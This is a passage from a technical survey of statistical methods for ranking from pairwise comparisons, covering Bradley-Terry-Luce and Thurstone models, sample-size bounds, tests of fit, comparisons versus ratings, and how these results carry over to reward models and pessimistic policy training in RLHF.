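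*Strategic Candidacy in Generative AI Arenas* (2026) credits the equivalence to a 2024 paper by Siththaranjan and colleagues, and warns that it may fail if some pairs are compared more often than others. For example, suppose that A beats B 60 percent of the time, A beats C 70 percent of the time and B beats C 80 percent of the time. The Borda totals are 1.3 for A, 1.2 for B and 0.5 for C, which gives the same order as the majorities. But if A and B rarely meet, maximum likelihood ranks them mostly by their results against C, which B beats more often than A does. If A and B play C equally often, B ranks first when fewer than 20 percent of all comparisons are between A and B.

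Ordinary maximum likelihood gives each comparison equal weight, so frequent pairs have more influence. Rajkumar and Agarwal's guarantee under low noise requires giving each pair equal weight instead. Arena's weighting of votes also reduces the influence of frequent pairs.

A version of the equivalence holds under one kind of uneven sampling, in which both items in each comparison are drawn independently from the same distribution. Maximum likelihood then ranks the items by their chance of beating a random opponent from that distribution. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) uses this form of the Borda score to describe reward models. With unlimited data and a reward function flexible enough to give any score to any answer, training ranks answers by their Borda scores. The ranking can still change with the distribution. In the last example, B overtakes A once C makes up more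 than half of the draws.

### How many comparisons do the guarantees require?

The published bounds on the number of comparisons needed can be very large. For 10 items sampled evenly, with a score gap of 0.05 and 95 percent confidence, Rajkumar and Agarwal's bound for Borda count is about 8.4 billion comparisons. This is an upper bound, and Borda count can succeed with far fewer.

A direct argument gives a much smaller number when all pairs meet equally often. Divide each Borda total by d−1 to get the item's average chance of winning, and let Δ be the smallest gap between two items' averages. The ranking is correct if every estimated average is within Δ/2 of its true value. Each estimate is an average of 2n/d independent outcomes, so Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound for such averages, shows that the ranking is correct with probability at least 1−δ if

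```
n  >=  (d / Δ²) log(2d/δ)
```

With d = 10 and Δ = δ = 0.05, this is about 24,000 comparisons. Even this is cautious, since a normal approximation suggests that roughly 7,000 would be enough. In Rajkumar and Agarwal's experiments, the algorithms behaved as the theory predicted, but the results don't imply that billions of comparisons are necessary.

Rank Centrality is harder to bound because its ranking depends on the whole random walk. Suppose every observed share of wins is within ε of the true probability, and let p_min be the smallest winning probability in the matrix. The fractions of time that the walker spends on the items then change by at most 2ε/p_min in total. If g is the smallest gap between two of these fractions, the order is right as long as 2ε/p_min is less than g. Applying Hoeffding's inequality to each pair gives a sufficient number of comparisons:

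```
n  >=  d² log(d²/δ) / (p_min² g²)
```

Under the BTL model, the fractions equal the strengths, scaled to sum to 1. If 10 items have strengths evenly spaced from 0.0775 to 0.1225, this bound requires about 200 million comparisons, while the direct bound for Borda count requires about 460,000.

Most of this difference comes from the proof for Rank Centrality, not from the algorithm itself, which matches maximum likelihood's rate under the BTL model when the range of scores is fixed. The proof requires all 45 observed shares to be accurate and is based on the worst case, in which their errors add up, whereas the proof for Borda count accounts for the errors in an item's matches cancelling out.

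### What a weaker model costs

An analyst can fit a more flexible model instead of relying on a BTL fit to get the order right. One such model, strong stochastic transitivity, assumes only that the items have an order and that a higher item is at least as likely as a lower one to beat any given opponent.

Every BTL model satisfies strong stochastic transitivity, and every matrix that satisfies it is low-noise. Borda count and equally weighted maximum likelihood therefore find the right order under this condition, given enough data on every pair. The four-item matrix above is low-noise but violates strong stochastic transitivity, because item 3 ranks below item 4 but has a much better chance against item 2.

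Shah, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2015), in *Stochastically Transitive Models for Pairwise Comparisons*, illustrated what scores can miss with four cars. Their fuel economies are 20, 18, 12 and 6 kilometres per litre, and car 1 is also the most comfortable, followed by cars 2, 3 and 4. Buyers always choose the more economical car if the difference is at least 10. Otherwise, they tend to choose the more comfortable one. The chances that the first-named car wins are:

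| Pair | 1 v 2 | 3 v 4 | 1 v 3 | 2 v 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance | 6/8 | 5/8 | 7/8 | 1 |

If scores explained these choices, the first two chances would imply that w_1 − w_2 is larger than w_3 − w_4. Rearranging gives w_1 − w_3 > w_2 − w_4, so car 1 should beat car 3 at least as often as car 2 beats car 4. But car 1 beats car 3 less often than that, and the contradiction remains if another increasing curve replaces the logistic one. Shah and colleagues used the same pattern to construct matrices for any number of items from four upwards that stay a fixed distance from every such model. In their simulations, the error of a Thurstone fit to data of this kind levelled off as items were added, while the error of a more flexible method kept falling.

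The extra flexibility costs surprisingly little when every pair meets. With one comparison per pair, the minimax risk for the preference matrix, measured as the average squared error per entry, is between

```
c / d     and     C log² d / d
```

The rate for parametric models such as BTL is 1/d, so assuming only strong stochastic transitivity increases the rate by at most a factor of order log² d.

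However, the method that achieves the upper bound searches over all possible orders of the items, and Shah and colleagues suspect that no fast algorithm can carry it out. A method based on the singular values of the data runs faster, and its estimates also converge, but at a slower rate.

Assuming even less makes estimating the probabilities practically hopeless. Weak stochastic transitivity requires only that if A beats B at least half the time and B beats C at least half the time, then A beats C at least half the time. Shah and colleagues proved that this assumption reduces the worst-case error hardly at all compared with assuming nothing. (They also describe weak transitivity as identical to Rajkumar and Agarwal's low-noise condition. The earlier example with winning chances of 51, 51 and 99 percent is a counterexample, because it is weakly transitive but not low-noise.)

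When only some pairs are compared, we can still recover all the BTL scores from any connected graph if each compared pair meets often enough. *Worst-case vs Average-case Design for Estimation from Fixed Pairwise Comparisons* (Pananjady, Mao and colleagues, 2017) showed that this fails under strong stochastic transitivity, even in a special case where the better item always has the same chance of winning.

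In a star, for example, suppose the hub is the best item. It then beats each of the others equally often, and no number of matches against it can reveal their order. If an unknown order of the items must explain the data, a set of m items that never meet one another leads to a worst-case average squared error of at least

```
m (m-1) / (4d²)
```

however much data there are. For a star with 100 items, this is 0.24, almost as large as the 0.25 that results from calling every match even when the better item always wins.

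Sparse expanders have the same weakness, though they are nearly as accurate as the complete graph under BTL. If each item has four opponents, there is a group of at least a fifth of the items in which no two are compared with each other. For long lists, the worst-case error is therefore at least about 0.01, which corresponds to a typical error of 0.1 in each winning probability. Sparse designs work under BTL because of its assumption that results against common opponents reveal how two items would do against each other, and it may not be possible to test this assumption from the comparisons.

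Pananjady and colleagues proved that accurate estimation becomes possible on many commonly used graphs if the experimenter assigns items to positions in the graph at random. The error then depends on the graph only through the number of opponents each item has, so a bottleneck does not by itself increase the error.

### Testing whether the data fit

Bradley's taste test already included a test of fit, but the classical tests rely on large-sample approximations. Makur and Singh (2024), in *Minimax Hypothesis Testing for the Bradley-Terry-Luce Model*, asked how large a departure from BTL any test can detect. They measure the departure by the distance to the nearest BTL matrix, which is roughly the typical error in a winning probability. If all pairs meet k times, the smallest reliably detectable departure is of order

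```
1 / √(dk)
```

With 100 items and 10 comparisons per pair, this is about 0.03, ignoring constants. The standard error of each pair's share of wins is about 0.16, so such a departure is too small to detect from any single pair. The test detects it by pooling the evidence from all 4,950 pairs.

Their test uses Rank Centrality's random walk, in which the flows between any two items balance under the BTL model. The test estimates the imbalance in these flows and rejects the model if the total is too large. In the four-item matrix above, the flow from item 2 to item 3 is about nine times as large as the flow back. To separate real imbalance from noise, the test needs at least two comparisons for each pair it uses.

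A departure from the BTL model that is too small to detect may still affect the ranking. Makur and Singh constructed an example in which one item wins 42 percent of its matches against half of the field, and another loses almost every match against 8 percent of the field. Both are even with nearly everyone else. The second item has a slightly higher Borda total, but Rank Centrality puts the first one ahead. As the number of items grows, this matrix approaches the BTL family at a rate of 1/√d, the same rate as the detection threshold for a fixed k. The Borda totals differ by only 0.01 of a win over the whole field, so the example shows that a small departure can change the order of nearly tied items, but it doesn't show that large mistakes are likely.

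Makur and Singh (2025), in *Hypothesis Testing for Generalized Thurstone Models*, extended the approach to other curves, including Thurstone's, using maximum likelihood instead of the random walk. Their bounds on the detection threshold match for complete graphs but not for cycles or grids. On a cycle, the upper bound is of order 1/√(dk) and the lower bound 1/(d√k).

No test can check the BTL model on pairs that are never compared, and on some comparison graphs the model can't be tested at all. Singh and Davidov proved for numerical comparisons that their tests have no power if the compared pairs form a tree. The same holds for wins and losses, because a tree on d items has d−1 pairs, and d−1 free scores can exactly fit any set of win shares between 0 and 1. A star is a tree, so an evaluator who compares every language model only with one anchor gets a perfect fit whether or not the BTL model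 holds. Testing the BTL model requires some comparisons among the other language models.

Failing to reject a model is not evidence that it holds, especially when data are scarce. Toyoda (2026), in *A Likelihood-Ratio Test for Verifying Weak Stochastic Transitivity*, therefore took a violation of weak transitivity as the null hypothesis. For every three items, the test measures how strongly the results contradict the nearest pattern that violates transitivity. It affirms transitivity at the 5 percent level if the smallest of these values exceeds 4.23, regardless of the number of items.

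Consider the earlier example in which A beats B 60 percent of the time, A beats C 70 percent of the time and B beats C 80 percent of the time. The nearest violation changes only the result between A and C, to an even match. If the observed shares equal these probabilities, the statistic is

```
2k [ 0.7 log(1.4) + 0.3 log(0.6) ]  =  0.165 k
```

Twenty comparisons per pair give 3.3, which is too low, while 30 give 4.9, which is high enough. The test requires the same number of comparisons for every pair. A positive result supports only the existence of a consistent order, and does not show that BTL scores predict the winning chances correctly.

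The BTL model fits some real data better than others. Singh and Davidov found persistent cycles among American professional basketball teams. In professional tennis, *Pairwise Comparisons without Stochastic Transitivity* (2025) found that BTL predicted 65.8 percent of held-out matches correctly, against 65.2 percent for a model that allows cycles. The paper suggests that top tennis players have few weaknesses that particular opponents can exploit, whereas players of the video game StarCraft II can choose units that counter their opponents' choices. When cycles are weak, the BTL model can predict more accurately because it has fewer parameters, even if it is not exactly true.

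## Are comparisons better than numerical ratings?

Shah and colleagues showed that the squared error of the estimated scores depends on the number of items, d, and the number of answers, n, in the same way whether people compare items or give them numerical ratings. This is true even though a comparison has only two outcomes, and so carries at most one bit of information, while a rating from 0 to 100 can take 101 values.

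### Why the rate is the same

Suppose each rating equals the item's true score plus independent normal noise with standard deviation σ_c. If people rate each of the d items n/d times, the average rating of an item has variance σ_c²d/n. Adding up the d items gives

```
squared error from ratings  =  σ_c² d² / n
```

(Proposition 5 in the journal article by Shah and colleagues has d/n instead of d²/n, for both ratings and comparisons. That is the error per item, as the 2014 version, *When is it Better to Compare than to Score?*, correctly states. Their general theorem on squared error also gives d²/n for comparisons.)

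The noise in a comparison now matters too, so its scale σ can no longer be fixed at 1. In the Thurstone model, σ is the standard deviation of the noise in the difference that a judge perceives between two items. If all pairs meet equally often and the scores are equal, the large-sample error is

```
squared error from comparisons  =  (π/4) σ² (d-1)² / n
```

This is also of order d²/n. If the judge reported the perceived difference as a number, each answer would measure the true difference with variance σ². Reporting only which item seemed better raises the variance to (π/2)σ², or 57 percent more. The loss is small because, when two items are close, the size of the perceived difference is mostly noise.

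### How much noise can comparisons have?

Since both errors are proportional to d²/n, their ratio hardly depends on the number of items or answers. It depends on σ, σ_c and the score bound B. The bound matters because a comparison between items with very different scores provides little information, whereas a rating is equally precise at any score.

The proven bounds leave the question undecided over a very wide range of noise levels. With B = σ, the constants in *When is it Better to Compare than to Score?* guarantee an advantage for comparisons only when ratings are about 100 times as noisy as comparisons, and an advantage for ratings only when comparisons are about 240 times as noisy as ratings.

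Large-sample theory gives a more useful answer. For many items with equal scores, comparisons have the smaller error if σ is below 1.13σ_c. If half the items have score B and half −B, with B = σ, the threshold falls to 0.88σ_c. (In the BTL model with equal scores, comparisons are better if σ is below 0.71σ_c. The number is lower because σ is not a standard deviation there. The noise in a BTL comparison has a standard deviation of 1.81σ.)

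For example, with 10 items with equal scores, 900 answers and σ_c = 1, ratings give a squared error of 0.10 once the estimates are centred. Comparisons give 0.07 if σ = 1 and 0.14 if σ = √2.

The second value of σ, √2 σ_c, applies when a judge compares two items by silently rating each one and subtracting, because the comparison then includes the noise of both ratings. In that case, ratings are better. Comparisons can be better only if people compare items more accurately than they rate them.

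### Seven tasks on Mechanical Turk

Comparisons may be more informative than ratings when people make them directly. Someone who compares two photographs may use a different mental process, with less noise than two separate guesses at age. An analyst can also derive comparisons from ratings by checking which of two items has the higher rating. By the data-processing inequality, a theorem of information theory, this conversion cannot add information, but the theorem does not apply to comparisons that people make directly.

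Shah and colleagues compared the two methods on Amazon Mechanical Turk, using seven tasks with 100 workers each. They randomly assigned each worker to give either numbers or comparisons, then converted the numbers into comparisons by pairing consecutive answers. A tie counted as half an error. The tasks involving taglines and search results have no correct answers, so their error is the share of answers that disagreed with each other.

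| Task | Error, direct comparisons | Error, converted ratings | Median time, comparisons | Median time, ratings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Areas of circles | 6% | 17% | 98 s | 181 s |
| Ages from photographs | 13% | 17% | 31 s | 70 s |
| Distances between cities | 17% | 20% | 84 s | 144 s |
| Spelling mistakes in a text | 40% | 42% | 316 s | 525 s |
| Pitch of piano notes | 20% | 29% | 66 s | 134 s |
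| Quality of taglines | 44% | 42% | 251 s | 342 s |
| Relevance of search results | 31% | 35% | 105 s | 185 s |

Direct comparisons had the lower error in every task except taglines, but several of the differences are small. *Two-Sample Testing on Ranked Preference Data and the Role of Modeling Assumptions* (Rastogi, Balakrishnan and colleagues, 2020) gives the number of answers for every task except circles. By a rough calculation from these counts, only the difference for piano notes exceeds two standard errors among these tasks, and the opposite result for taglines could easily be due to chance. The difference for circles is much too large to be due to chance.

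Rastogi and colleagues also tested whether direct comparisons and converted ratings had the same winning probabilities, without assuming the BTL model or any other. They rejected the hypothesis that the probabilities were the same across the six tasks together (p = 0.003). Individually, only the task about ages showed a significant difference (p = 0.001). The test detects any difference and does not show which kind of answer is more accurate. But the result is further evidence that people don't compare items simply by rating them first.

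From the lower error rates, Shah and colleagues inferred that σ is typically below √2 σ_c. (In their 2015 preprint, they inferred that σ is below σ_c, which doesn't follow.) This doesn't make comparisons the better choice, because σ must be below 1.13σ_c even when the scores are equal. When σ is between 1.13σ_c and √2 σ_c, direct comparisons are more accurate than ratings converted to comparisons, but the original ratings still give better estimates of the scores.

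Per answer, comparisons were also not consistently faster than ratings. Workers finished the comparison tasks in 27 to 56 percent less time, but the published counts imply that they gave only half as many answers. For example, a worker who saw ten photographs made either ten guesses or five comparisons. Over the six tasks with known counts, a comparison took between 11 percent less time than a rating (6.2 seconds against 7.0, for ages) and 47 percent more (50 seconds against 34, for taglines).

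### Estimates from five workers

Shah and colleagues tested which data gave better final estimates by drawing five workers at random from each group, fitting the Thurstone model to the comparisons and the normal model to the ratings, and repeating this 100 times. Only three tasks were suitable, because two of the others had no correct answers, the circles differed from worker to worker, and the comparison graph for the photographs was disconnected. The rank correlation in the table is Kendall's tau, which is 1 if the estimated order is entirely correct and around 0 if it is random.

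| Task | Squared error per item, comparisons | Squared error per item, ratings | Rank correlation, comparisons | Rank correlation, ratings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spelling | 0.358 | 0.350 | 0.277 | 0.129 |
| Distances | 0.168 | 0.330 | 0.547 | 0.085 |
| Piano notes | 0.444 | 0.508 | 0.513 | 0.304 |

In *When is it Better to Compare than to Score?*, ratings had a lower squared error than comparisons for spelling, but the difference was only 0.008, which is small relative to the standard deviations of 0.12 and 0.21 between runs. Comparisons gave the better ranking in all three tasks, even though the five workers who made them gave half as many answers.

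Shah and colleagues attribute the spelling result to the similar noise in the two kinds of answer. That doesn't explain the distance result, where comparisons did far better although the raw error rates were almost as close (17 and 20 percent). The 2014 version gave 46 percent for converted distance ratings, which would fit the explanation, but the journal article changed this figure without changing the estimation results. Another possible reason is that the noise in the ratings isn't normally distributed. One wild guess at a distance can badly distort an average of five, whereas a mistaken comparison counts as only one wrong answer, however large the mistake.

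Comparisons also avoid some calibration problems. If one person rates everything ten points too high and another rates everything ten points too low, an item's average depends on who rated it. This bias cancels out if everyone rates every item, as in these experiments, but not if different people rate different items.

For a new task, *When is it Better to Compare than to Score?* recommends a small trial. The experimenter collects both ratings and comparisons for a few items whose true values are known, estimates the noise in each, and then chooses between them.

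### Choosing the best of several options

A third possibility is to show people m items and ask for the best one. In the usual model, which follows from Luce's axiom, the chance of picking an item is its share of the total strength of the items shown. Shah and colleagues proved that, for any fixed m, the best achievable rates are still d/n for the Laplacian error and d²/n for the squared error. Asking about every set of m items equally often achieves both rates. The choice of m affects only the constants, and the bounds on those constants are too loose to show which m is best.

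If the scores are equal and the sets are evenly spread, large-sample theory gives the constant exactly:

```
squared error  =  [ m / (m-1) ] (d-1)² / n
```

The factor is 2 for pairs, 1.5 for three options and 1.33 for four. Choosing the best of four therefore reduces the error by a third compared with the same number of pairwise comparisons, and adding more options can never reduce it by more than half. A full ranking of four items is much more informative, since it amounts to a choice among four, then among three, then between two. Under this model, it carries about as much information as 3.8 pairwise comparisons.

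These gains depend on people judging a longer list as carefully as a pair. Shah and colleagues expect the noise to grow with m, and cite advice from psychology that people should be shown no more than seven options. Reading four long answers also takes about twice as long as reading two, and the extra time could easily outweigh a one-third reduction in error.

### Judging text from language models

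*Which Method(s) to Pick when Evaluating Large Language Models with Humans?* (Popp, Keck and colleagues, 2025) compared ratings, pairwise comparisons and other methods on the same eight texts. The texts were a good and a bad answer from each of four models, including GPT-4 and Llama 2. Each participant used one method to judge the texts on ten criteria, such as correctness and readability.

| | Ratings | Pairwise comparisons |
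|---|---|---|
| Average time per participant | 26 minutes | 61 minutes |
| Participants recommended to distinguish the eight texts | 13 | 187 |
| Estimated cost | €69 | €2,297 |

GPT-4 came first with every method, but the order of the other models varied. Three of the five people interviewed about pairwise comparisons found the task tedious or exhausting.

The difference in session length depends heavily on the design. Participants who made comparisons judged all 28 pairs on every criterion, giving 280 answers, while the others gave only 80 ratings. Each comparison was faster, at about 13 seconds against 20 for a rating. Using fewer pairs would have shortened the session, and seven pairs are enough to connect eight texts. The recommended numbers of participants are also uncertain, because they come from effect sizes in a small pilot study with five interviewees per method.

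One can also combine the two formats by asking which answer is better and by how much. Whitfill and Slocum (2025), in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, asked five people how much they would pay to replace one model's answer with another's, and collected more than 25,000 such judgments. The participants reported that this took 6 to 10 percent longer than a plain choice. A model trained on the amounts predicted new amounts with 56 percent less squared error than one trained on plain choices, though this test favours the first model.

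For two answers of nearly equal quality, the Thurstone calculation above suggests that asking for a numerical difference instead of a plain choice reduces the error by up to 36 percent, if the noise is the same. Whitfill and Slocum want the numbers for a different reason. People may nearly always prefer an answer without a spelling mistake to one with it, and likewise for dangerous medical advice. The BTL model then infers similar score differences, although the second improvement matters far more. More comparisons would not fix this, because the scores measure how consistently people prefer an answer, not how much they care. Developers sometimes collect the strength of a preference and then discard it. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes early work that collected preferences on an eight-point scale but reduced them to binary choices for training.

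The evidence is mixed when language models are the judges. *MENLO* (2025), which covers 47 languages, found that model judges were up to 18 percent more accurate at picking the preferred answer when they saw two answers side by side than when they scored each alone. But *The Comparative Trap* (Jeong, Park and colleagues, 2025) found that side-by-side judging strengthened the judges' bias towards long answers and an authoritative tone. *Pairwise or Pointwise?* (2025) also found that side-by-side judging amplified unimportant differences in style, and that the resulting preferences could form cycles.

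## How do the bounds carry over to reward models?

Developers often train language models on human preferences by reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF* (2025) summarises in three steps. They first fine-tune a model on example answers. They then have it write pairs of answers to many prompts, ask people which answer in each pair is better, and fit a reward model to the choices using the BTL likelihood. Finally, they train the language model, called the policy at this stage, to write answers with high rewards, and penalise it for moving too far from the fine-tuned model.

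In a reward model, each answer is an item and its reward is its score, but the comparison graph is too sparse for the item-by-item results to apply. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* notes that a preference data set with N answers often has only N/2 comparisons, because each answer appears once. By contrast, the chatbot arena data it cites had 1.7 million comparisons among 130 models. If each answer appears once, 100,000 comparisons form a graph of 100,000 separate pairs. Its spectral gap is zero, the winner of every pair gets an infinite score, and answers in different pairs cannot be compared. Even perfect scores for these answers would not help score the new answers that the policy will mostly write.

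### From items to features

A reward model avoids this problem by calculating rewards from features that many answers share. In the simplest case, it turns an answer and its prompt into a list φ of p numbers and takes a weighted sum:

```
reward of answer a   =  θ'φ(a)

P(a beats b)         =  1 / (1 + exp(-θ'x)),     x = φ(a) - φ(b)
```

The features usually come from the last layer of a language model. If they are fixed, only the p weights in θ need to be estimated, and the problem is logistic regression on the feature differences x. The original BTL model is the special case in which each item has its own feature.

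The other quantities translate in the same way:

| Comparing items | Fitting a reward model |
|---|---|
| d scores, of which d−1 are free | p weights |
| Laplacian L | Σ, the average of xx' over the comparisons |
| Laplacian error e'Le | e'Σe, the squared error in a reward difference, averaged over the comparisons |
| Connected graph | Feature differences that cover all p directions |
| Spectral gap | Smallest eigenvalue of Σ |
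| Effective resistance between two items | z'(nΣ)†z for two answers whose features differ by z |
| Adding a constant to every score changes nothing | Features that depend only on the prompt cancel out |

The matrix Σ is the covariance matrix of the feature differences, apart from centring. The proof of the upper bound for maximum likelihood needs only two changes: Σ replaces L, and the trace of Σ†Σ is at most p. If all rewards lie between −B and B, the version of the proof that compares slopes gives

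```
expected e'Σe   <=   p / (4γ² n)
```

where γ is the same worst-case curvature as before. The number of answers doesn't appear. With 4,000 features, 100,000 comparisons and B = 1, the bound is 0.91, or a typical error of 0.95 in a reward difference. The large-sample formula for nearly equal rewards, 4p/n, gives a typical error of 0.4.

### Two hundred answers and two features

Suppose people compare 200 answers in 100 pairs, and no answer appears twice. Only two features matter, namely whether an answer is accurate and whether it is polite. In 50 pairs, one answer has both qualities and the other has neither, and the answer with both wins 40 times. In the other 50, an accurate but rude answer meets a polite but inaccurate one, and the accurate answer wins 30 times. The feature differences are (1, 1) and (1, −1), so the maximum likelihood weights satisfy

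```
θ_accurate + θ_polite  =  log(40/10)  =  1.39
θ_accurate - θ_polite  =  log(30/20)  =  0.41
```

The weights are 0.90 for accuracy and 0.49 for politeness, each with a standard error of about 0.23. The fitted model predicts that an accurate but rude answer would beat an answer with neither quality 71 percent of the time, although nobody compared two such answers.

The four combinations of features come from *Error Bounds for Statistical Estimators in BTL Model* (Li and Xu, 2026), which uses them to show that the data can determine the weights even when the comparison graph is disconnected. Whether the data can do so depends on which pairs people compare. If all 100 pairs had been of the first kind, the data would determine only the sum of the accuracy and politeness weights, not each weight separately.

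### The guarantee of Zhu, Jordan and Jiao

Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023), in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, took what they called the first step towards a theoretical framework for RLHF. They generalised Shah and colleagues' upper bound from items to fixed features. For any λ > 0, with probability at least 1−δ,

```
e'(Σ + λI)e   <=   C [ (p + log(1/δ)) / (γ² n)  +  λM² ]
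```

where M is the largest allowed length of the weight vector and I is the identity matrix. The λ terms keep the bound usable when the data leave some directions untested and Σ has no inverse. (The lemma prints γ with exponents half as large as they should be. The proof gives the value used here.) Earlier work on related problems in reinforcement learning had similar bounds with slightly worse logarithmic factors.

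Zhu and colleagues also studied data in which a person ranks K answers at once. The developers of InstructGPT, a predecessor of ChatGPT, split each ranking into K(K−1)/2 pairs and fitted the BTL model to them as if they were separate comparisons. Zhu and colleagues proved that this method converges, but that fitting the full ranking model gives estimates with a smaller large-sample variance. In their simulations with three features, the full model's advantage was larger for rankings of nine answers than for rankings of four.

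### Coverage

A small e'Σe means that the reward model is accurate, on average, for pairs like those in the training data. For two other answers whose features differ by z, the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives

```
| error in the reward difference |   <=   √(z'Σ⁻¹z) × √(e'Σe)
```

The factor z'Σ⁻¹z measures how poorly the data cover the direction z. It averages exactly p over the training comparisons, whichever pairs people compare, but it has no upper limit for new pairs. Suppose one feature differs by 1 in half of 10,000 comparisons, and another differs by 1 in only 1% of them. If the two vary independently and the rewards within each pair are nearly equal, the standard errors of their weights are about 0.03 and 0.2. The weight of a feature that never differs within a pair can't be estimated.

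Poor coverage matters more for reward models than for rankings because policy training searches for answers with high estimated rewards, and some of those estimates are high only because they are wrong. Errors are largest where coverage is poor, so the search can lead to poorly covered answers whose rewards are overestimated.

Zhu and colleagues gave an example in which this happens no matter how much data there is. The reward for each of four answers depends on two features, with true weights of −1 for feature 1 and 0.1 for feature 2.

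| Answer | Feature 1 | Feature 2 | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | −0.9 |
| 2 | 1 | 0 | −1.0 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 0 | 1 | 0.1 |

Of the n comparisons, n−1 are between answers 1 and 2, which differ only in feature 2. Only the remaining one, between answers 2 and 3, provides evidence about feature 1. Answer 2 is much worse than answer 3 but wins that comparison with probability 0.27. When it does, maximum likelihood gives feature 1 a positive weight. A greedy policy, which always chooses the answer with the highest estimated reward, then picks answer 1 instead of answer 4 and loses 1.0 in true reward.

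Zhu and colleagues proved that the average loss is at least 0.1 for every n greater than 1. For large n it is about 0.27, because further comparisons between answers 1 and 2 give no information about feature 1. The fit on the training pairs still looks excellent. With 10,000 comparisons and their limit on the weights, e'Σe is about 0.0006 even when the policy makes the mistake.

### Pessimism

The remedy that Zhu and colleagues propose is to judge each policy by the lowest value that the data make plausible. Let z be the average features of the policy's answers minus the features of some reference answer, and let f be the square root of the bound on e'(Σ + λI)e. The pessimistic value is

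```
z'θ̂  -  f √( z'(Σ + λI)⁻¹ z )
```

where θ̂ is the maximum likelihood estimate. In the example, take answer 3 as the reference. Answer 4 differs from it only in feature 2, which the data measure well, so its penalty shrinks in proportion to 1/√n. Answers 1 and 2 also differ from it in feature 1. Their penalties don't shrink, because there is still only one comparison to go on, and they outweigh the benefit of one lucky win. The pessimistic policy therefore avoids answers 1 and 2, and its loss falls in proportion to 1/√n.

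The reference answer matters because only differences in reward affect the choice. If every available answer has feature 1, comparisons between them can't measure its weight, but that weight doesn't affect the choice either. Without a reference, every answer would still get a very large penalty. Zhu and colleagues suggest using the most common features in the data as the reference.

In general, the loss of the pessimistic policy is at most 2f times the square root for the best policy. The data therefore need to cover only the best policy's answers, not every answer a policy might give. Zhu and colleagues proved a lower bound of the same order, √(p/n), for problems with a fixed limit on this coverage term. In simulations of the four-answer example with 10 to 500 comparisons, the greedy policy still failed even though the estimated weights converged as measured by e'Σe, while the pessimistic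 policy's loss approached zero.

This calculation is impractical for a large neural network. Zhu and colleagues argue that the usual penalty for drifting from the original model is a substitute, since it keeps the policy near answers that the data cover. The substitute is crude because the penalty depends on how far the policy has moved, not on how uncertain the rewards are. It can limit an improvement that the data support well and still allow a small step in an untested direction. Zhu and colleagues connect their example to a 2022 observation by Leo Gao and colleagues that the true reward first rises and then falls as policy training continues.

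Another response is to collect better data. The bound suggests asking people next about the pair of answers with the largest z'(Σ + λI)⁻¹z, where z is the difference between their features. This is the counterpart of adding comparisons across a bottleneck in a graph.

### Sharper bounds for fixed features

Zhu and colleagues bound e'Σe. Bounding the squared error of the weights themselves requires dividing by the smallest eigenvalue of Σ, which makes the bound looser for the same reason that dividing by the spectral gap does.

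In September 2026, Li and Xu proved bounds that use the sum of the inverse eigenvalues instead. They had surveys in mind, in which an experimenter chooses pairs of products and asks people which they prefer, but the model is the same. They write the matrix as

```
Σ  =  Φ'LΦ
```

where L is the Laplacian of the comparison graph and each row of Φ lists the features of one item. The data can determine the weights exactly when no combination of features is constant within every connected piece of the graph. If each piece is a pair of answers to the same prompt, the prompt's length fails this test. That does no harm, because the policy only ever chooses between answers to the same prompt.

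The trace rate for items carries over to features. Li and Xu show that, once n is large enough, every method has a worst-case squared error in the weights of at least order tr(Σ⁻¹)/n. Maximum likelihood with no limit on the weights achieves this rate with high probability, up to a factor of log p and a factor that depends on how lopsided the compared pairs are.

The samples that the theorems require are large. Let m be the largest true reward difference within any compared pair, and let μ be the largest value of x'Σ⁻¹x among the compared pairs, divided by its average p. The estimate exists and is unique with high probability if n is at least a multiple of

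```
e^(3m) μ p^1.5 log³ d
```

where d is the number of items. Reaching the trace rate takes between order p^1.5 and order p² comparisons, ignoring the other factors, because maximum likelihood has a bias that fades slowly when there are many weights. With ten features and 100 products, the expression is at least 3,100. With 4,000 features and 200,000 answers, it is at least 460 million. These figures set the unspecified constant to 1, but they suggest that the theorem suits surveys better than reward models built on a language model's last layer.

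### Rewards with a wide range

The factor 1/γ² grows like e^(4B), or e^(2R) if R = 2B is the range of the rewards. A wide range is realistic, because people almost always prefer a correct solution to a wrong one. In Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding exp(R_max) scaling in RLHF through Preference-based Exploration*, the explanation starts from the slope of the winning-chance curve:

```
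error in a reward difference   ≈   error in the winning chance / slope of the curve
```

When two rewards differ by a large amount R, the slope of the win probability is about e^(−R), so a tiny error in that probability becomes a large error in the reward. Suppose two good answers have rewards of 6 and 8, and a poor one has a reward of 0. The good answers beat the poor one 99.75 and 99.97 percent of the time. Using these results to decide which good answer is better takes roughly 1,700 comparisons for each. If people compare the two good answers directly, three comparisons give a 96 percent chance of finding the better one.

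It therefore helps to choose opponents of similar quality, which is possible when developers collect preferences during training. Chen and colleagues proposed an algorithm called SE-POPO that does this in stages:

1. The current policy writes one answer to each prompt, and a fixed opponent writes the other. The first opponent is the original model.
2. After each comparison, the algorithm updates the policy. A bonus encourages it to try answers that might have a high chance of beating the opponent, rather than a high reward.
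3. At the end of the stage, the trained policy becomes the next opponent, and the process repeats about R times.

Each stage only has to improve on the last opponent by a constant amount of reward. Once the opponent is good enough that no answer's reward exceeds its own by more than 1, a shortfall in the winning chance translates into a shortfall in reward of at most 20R times as much, with no exponential factor. To come within ε of the best policy's reward, SE-POPO needs a number of comparisons of order

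```
p R^7 log(number of candidate reward functions) / ε²
```

up to logarithms. At R = 10, R^7 is about 50 times smaller than e^(2R), and at R = 20 it is about 180 million times smaller. For ranges between about 1.6 and 6.6 it is larger, so the new guarantee is not always the better one.

The result is consistent with the earlier finding that large score differences make estimation hard for every method, because SE-POPO only needs to produce a good policy, not estimate how bad the bad answers are. The theorem assumes that the probability that one answer beats another is a linear function of fixed features of the two answers, although an appendix extends it to more general models. *Data-dependent Exploration for Online Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) describes later work that also avoids the exponential factor by optimising preferences instead of rewards.

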